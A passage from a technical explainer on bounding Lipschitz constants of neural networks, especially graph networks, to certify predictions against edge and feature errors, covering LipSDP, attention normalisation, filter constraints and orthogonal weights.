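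Rescaling the hidden units can also tighten the product bound. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged. In the example, halving the first unit and doubling the second turns both layers into the identity, and the product falls from 4 to 1. The same rescaling works for graph networks that use the same weights at every node, since message passing mixes nodes but not features.

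### Inputs and slopes that cannot occur

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold for every input, including inputs that never occur. Suppose $x$ is 1 if a paper contains a certain word and 0 otherwise. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(50x-100)$ then always outputs 0, but it can still raise the global constant because its slope is 50 for $x>2$. Dot-product attention is an extreme case because it has no finite global constant.

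Bounds also combine slopes that cannot occur together. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each unit contributes a slope of 1 when it is on, and a bound that allows both to be on at once gives 2, as does the product of the two layer norms.

Ruling out impossible combinations makes the exact constant hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the problem is NP-hard, at least as hard as the NP-complete problems mentioned earlier, even for a ReLU network with two weight layers. Their proof uses a network that adds up its hidden units. Each unit that is on adds its weight vector to the gradient, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest possible gradient. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, any subset of the units can be on, so computing the constant requires finding the subset whose vectors have the longest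 sum. With 100 units there are about $10^{30}$ subsets, and no known algorithm finds the best one quickly in every case.

### Errors that grow with depth

Linear relaxations treat individual units more precisely, but their errors also accumulate. Suppose every layer of a network copies a number $x$ between $-1$ and 1 by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the margin is $0.8+x-y$, where $y$ is the last copy. Since $y=x$, the margin is always 0.8. With one copying layer, replacing every ReLU by its triangle relaxation allows $y$ to exceed $x$ by up to 0.5, so the certified margin is 0.3. With two layers, the excess can reach 0.83 and the bound drops to $-0.03$, so the certificate fails. With three layers, the bound is $-0.28$. When the graph is uncertain, relaxing the products of edges and hidden features adds a further error in every layer.

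Depth also increases the number of nodes one edge can affect. In a graph without loops where every node has four links, there are 17 nodes within two steps of a given node, 161 within four and 1,457 within six. In a six-layer averaging network, a prediction depends on the links of all 485 nodes within five steps. A local budget of one error per node allows errors at all 485 at once.

Part of this is a real risk, since many small errors can add up. But a bound that adds the lengths of the errors' effects treats those effects as if they all pushed the scores in the same direction, which the actual weights may not allow. The factor $1+\delta\sqrt N$ of Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro has a similar flaw, but it grows with the size of the graph rather than the depth of the network.

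### Semidefinite estimates

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the whole network at once instead of multiplying layer norms. Compare two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Let the input of hidden unit $i$ differ by $\Delta z_i$ and its output by $\Delta y_i$. The slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, so

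$$\Delta y_i\,(\Delta z_i-\Delta y_i)\ge0.$$

For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, their method, LipSDP, looks for numbers $t_i\ge0$ and the smallest $\rho$ such that

$$\|W_2\,\Delta y\|^2+2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta y_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta y_i)\;\le\;\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2,\qquad \Delta z=W_1\Delta x,$$

for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$. The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so the output changes by at most $\sqrt\rho$ times the length of $\Delta x$. The condition is equivalent to a certain matrix having no positive eigenvalues, and finding the smallest $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem with reliable solvers.

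In the example with the factors 2 and 0.5, using a separate number $t_i$ for each unit gives the exact constant, 1. A faster version with one shared number per layer gives 2.125, which is still better than the product bound of 4. But for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, even the version with separate numbers gives 2, because it doesn't account for the two units never being on together.

The method also helps with residual networks, which add a block's input to its output. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) derives a simple bound and a semidefinite bound for blocks of the form $Hx+G\,\phi(Wx)$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. For ReLU the simple bound is $\|H\|+\|G\|\|W\|$, which is 2 for the block $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and about a billion for thirty such blocks in a row. The semidefinite bound is 1 for each block,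 which is exact.

Fazlyab and colleagues propose a third version, which also links every pair of hidden units, as the most accurate, but it is wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample in which a network approximating a cosine has a steepest slope of about 1, but the method returns an arbitrarily small constant.

The error is in an inequality for pairs of units. Suppose one unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from $-1$ to 0. Both inputs rise by 1, but after ReLU the first unit's output rises by 1 and the second's stays at 0. The inequality requires equal rises in the inputs to produce equal rises in the outputs. The two versions without links between units remain valid.

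Fazlyab and colleagues also report that their estimates are close to the norm of the product of all weight matrices, which they use as a lower bound on the true constant. But for a ReLU network, this norm is a lower bound only if some input activates all units at once. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the norm is 2, twice the true constant. An estimate close to this norm is therefore not necessarily tight.

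The main practical limit is the number of hidden units. With one number per unit, the calculation took 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. A graph network has a copy of each hidden unit at every node, so a layer with 16 units per node has 43,328 units on Cora. Cutting the graph down to one node's neighbourhood makes the problem smaller, but this helps less as layers are added.

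For very deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues calculate a Lipschitz constant for each group of layers and multiply the results, which makes the bound loose again wherever the network is split into groups. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by splitting the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods of this kind as generally much less scalable than multiplying norms.

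### Upper and lower bounds on trained networks

Any measured slope is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compare the steepest slope at the training points with the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. In a test with two input features and three classes, the steepest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 in a dense search of the whole input region. The network's Lipschitz constant was therefore at least 144.2, and the product of 389.1 was less than three times as large.

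For the 50-layer ResNet50, the gap between the lower and upper bounds was about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around $10^{27}$ with random weights, before training.

Khromov and Singh argue that the true sensitivity on realistic inputs is close to the lower bound. For the smaller ResNet18, they took the 1,000 images where the network's slope was steepest and tested a million mixtures of them. The slopes at these mixtures were less than twice those at the original images. This makes it implausible that the true sensitivity is $10^{40}$ times larger, but sampling cannot rule out a steeper point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. A wrong mask may also produce inputs unlike any in the sample, such as an image with a missing block.

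Width affects the bounds differently from depth. In convolutional networks trained on small images, both bounds rose with width until the network could fit all its training data, and then fell. A wide, shallow network may therefore be easier to certify than a narrow, deep one.

### Telling a loose bound from a fragile network

When a certificate fails, the librarian needs to know whether to look for a better proof or a better network. An attack can help answer this. A simple one tries every permitted edge flip, keeps the flip that lowers the margin most, and repeats the search from the new graph. If the certificate covers $r$ flips and the attack succeeds with $a$, the true radius is at least $r$ and at most $a-1$. Three hypothetical results show how to read the interval:

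| Certified radius | Fewest flips in a successful attack | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The label is fragile, and no better bound can help |
| 3 | 5 | The true radius is 3 or 4 |
| 0 | none found with up to 20 | The bound is loose, the attack is weak, or both |

The comparison works only if the attack and the certificate use the same network and the same perturbation set. An attack that may flip any edge can succeed even where a certificate that covers only deletions is correct. If the interval stays wide, an exact solver can settle at least some of the cases.

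Across many predictions, the interval limits how much a better bound could gain. In Zügner and Günnemann's tests with 12 wrong words, the Citeseer network had certificates for 17% of the labels, and the attack changed about two thirds of them all, so a perfect certificate could have added only about 16 percentage points. The certified share was low mostly because the network was fragile, which explains why robust training helped so much there.

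Even if the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant agree, the certified radius can be much too small for a particular input, because the network may be steepest far from that input.

### The ratio of margin to constant

By the same $\sqrt2$ rule as before, the certificate for a label with margin $m$ covers input changes of length up to $m/(\sqrt2\,K)$, where $K$ is the bound on the Lipschitz constant. Reducing $K$ increases this radius unless $m$ shrinks by at least the same factor. Dividing all scores by ten, for example, divides both $m$ and $K$ by ten and leaves the radius unchanged, so a small Lipschitz constant is not by itself evidence of robustness.

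The same holds for edge flips. In the first section's example, a margin of 1.2 and a bound of 0.25 per flip certified two flips. Suppose a training method halves the bound to 0.125. The certificate then covers three flips if the margin falls to 0.9, but only one if it falls to 0.48. Rescaling hidden units is ideal because it leaves every margin unchanged. For the ten pairs of layers, it makes the certified radius a million times larger.

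Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 need not exclude any useful classifier, because dividing a network's scores by its constant, if finite, doesn't change any label. Probabilities calculated from such small scores stay close together, which can hamper training, but multiplying the scores by a fixed number before calculating them solves this. In practice, accuracy falls largely because methods enforce the limit layer by layer, which also excludes networks whose true constant is small but whose product of norms is large.

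Whatever the training method, the distance between graphs with different correct labels also limits their certified radii. If two such graphs are three flips apart and a network classifies both correctly, their radii can add up to at most two. Otherwise some graph would lie in both perturbation sets, and the network would have to give it both labels.

### Using the actual features

The bound $w^lB$ on the length of the hidden features covers the worst case over all graphs and inputs, but the actual features on the received graph are known. In the telescoping sum, one can arrange the steps so that $\nu_l$ depends only on these features. For an averaging network, adding a link from node $u$ with degree $d$ to node $v$ changes the average at $u$ by exactly

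$$\frac{h_v-\bar h_u}{d+2},$$

where $h_v$ is the feature vector of $v$ and $\bar h_u$ is the old average at $u$.

Suppose that $d=3$ and $w=1$, and that for every link that may be missing from the record, this difference has a length of at most 0.3 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. Then $\nu_1=0.06$ and $\nu_2=0.04$, so the output moves by at most 0.1, and the label is safe if its margin exceeds 0.14. The earlier bound for a two-layer network with $w=B=1$ required a margin of 1.13.

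This improvement does not affect accuracy, because the network stays the same. But the certificate needs a new calculation for each input, and the factors $R_l$ still grow with depth. Local information can reduce these factors too. If every ReLU between two layers stays active for all perturbations in the set, one can multiply the two weight matrices before taking the norm. In the example with the factors 2 and 0.5, the product of the matrices is the identity, which has norm 1.

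A local constant has to cover the whole perturbation set, so slopes measured at sampled points are not enough.

### Normalised graph attention

Attention layers can amplify errors because they may give almost all the weight to one neighbour. Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, divide each attention score by the norm of the learned query and the length of the longest feature vector in the neighbourhood. All scores then lie between $-1$ and 1. For $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most

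$$e\sqrt{m/n}+\sqrt8.$$

For a single node with four inputs, this is 4.2, whereas the ordinary layer may have no finite constant. The bound still grows quickly with depth. Each layer multiplies it by at least $\sqrt8$, so thirty layers give more than $10^{13}$. This bound applies to errors in the features, with the graph held fixed.

Limiting the scores also helps against a false edge. By the formula from the section on masks, one neighbour out of 11 can have at most 42% of the weight, compared with almost 100% when the scores are unlimited. But a false neighbour with a long feature vector also increases the divisor, which brings the weights of the genuine neighbours closer together. The exact formula for a wrongly shown entry no longer applies, because it holds only when the remaining weights keep their proportions.

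The drawback is that one neighbour's weight can be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times another's. In a neighbourhood of 101 nodes, the most important one can therefore receive no more than 7% of the total weight, even if it alone determines the answer.

Dasoulas and colleagues introduced the normalisation mainly to make deep networks trainable. On Cora, it raised the accuracy of a graph attention network from 38.2% to 79.4% with 15 layers, and from 29.5% to 69.3% with 30 layers. The network without normalisation reached 82.3% with two layers, so depth brought no benefit there. Depth helped when they deleted the features of all unlabelled papers, because information then had to travel farther. In that test, the best network without normalisation reached 65.3%, and the best normalised one, with 11 layers, reached 75.3%.

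### Constraints on filters

In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints*, Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021) limit the frequency response of every graph filter during training. A filter amplifies the Euclidean length of a change in the signal by at most the largest $|h(\lambda)|$ over the eigenvalues of the graph. After each training step, their algorithm moves the coefficients back to values that should satisfy a chosen limit $c$. The limit is meant as a hard constraint, unlike the penalty that Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna add to the training objective.

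The published correction step doesn't fully enforce the limit. It treats a change of coordinates as if it preserved the largest entry of a vector, but the change preserves only the Euclidean length. With $K$ coefficients, the response can therefore exceed $c$ by at most a factor of $\sqrt K$, which is about 2.2 for five coefficients. Dividing the limit by $\sqrt K$ beforehand restores the guarantee but makes the constraint stricter than necessary.

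If the graph may change, the eigenvalues are uncertain too, so Arghal and colleagues enforce the limit at randomly sampled eigenvalues. For five coefficients, their theorem requires 2,488 samples to ensure with 95% confidence that at most 5% of eigenvalues violate the limit. A worst-case certificate can't allow any violations, since a structural error may move an eigenvalue to a point where the limit fails. But the response is a polynomial in one variable, so checking the endpoints and turning points after training gives its exact maximum on an interval.

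The same procedure can limit the slope of the response, which determines the effect of wrong edges. The slope is also a polynomial, and its coefficients are multiples of the original ones. Halving the largest slope halves the bound $C\sqrt{2r}$ for $r$ edge flips, but also makes the filter less able to distinguish components with similar eigenvalues.

The experiments test only errors in the signals. In one task, a network had to find the source of a signal that had spread through a graph, and in another, it steered a flock of moving agents. The constrained network stayed accurate under much stronger noise than the ordinary one, and in the first task it lost very little accuracy on clean data. It also did about as well against deliberate attacks as a network trained on those attacks.

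### Orthogonal weights

If the columns of a square weight matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the matrix preserves the length of every vector. With such matrices, no layer has a most-stretched direction that could be misaligned with the next layer's, and the product of the layer norms is 1 at any depth. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) uses this idea in GCORN, a graph convolutional network that keeps its weight matrices close to this form during training. GCORN is designed to be robust to attacks on node features, measured as an expected value, and not to certify individual labels.

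For wrong edges, orthogonal weights reduce the bound from $Lw^LB\eta$ to $LB\eta$. The largest possible margin also falls, from $\sqrt2\,w^LB$ to $\sqrt2\,B$, so the requirement $L\eta<1$ remains.

With orthogonal weights, a network's actual margins can come closer to the maximum that the bound allows. In the network with ten misaligned pairs of layers, the actual margins are at most a millionth of $\sqrt2\,w^LB$. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid such losses, though ReLU and averaging still shrink the differences between classes.

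The restriction also removes some freedom, because a square orthogonal layer can rotate the features but can't strengthen a useful combination or weaken a misleading one. Only ReLU and layers that reduce the number of features can discard information. The first layer for Cora has to reduce the number anyway, for instance from 1,433 word entries to 16 features.

### Large models with enforced constants

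Networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant have progressed most on images. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks to billions of parameters. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy exceeded that of earlier Lipschitz networks by 8% for image changes of length 1 and by 3% for changes of length 36/255 (about 0.14). The two results come from separate models with different training settings, so developers have to decide before training whether small or large errors matter more.

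Transformers have proved much harder to bound tightly. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a small transformer with a Lipschitz constant below 2 that predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. A 145-million-parameter transformer with a constant below 10 reached only 21% on text from the internet, while an ordinary model reached 39.4%. Matching that accuracy raised the proven bound to $10^{264}$. With that bound, certifying a label against an input change of length 1 would require a margin of more than $10^{264}$.

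The true constant of that model may be many orders of magnitude smaller than the bound. The model trained without the usual normalisation layers and other measures that keep a transformer's internal values under control, which would be surprising if it amplified typical inputs by anything close to the bound. But the proof still multiplies the worst cases of all layers. Replacing the common optimiser AdamW with a newer one, Muon, lowered the bound modestly with the same accuracy.
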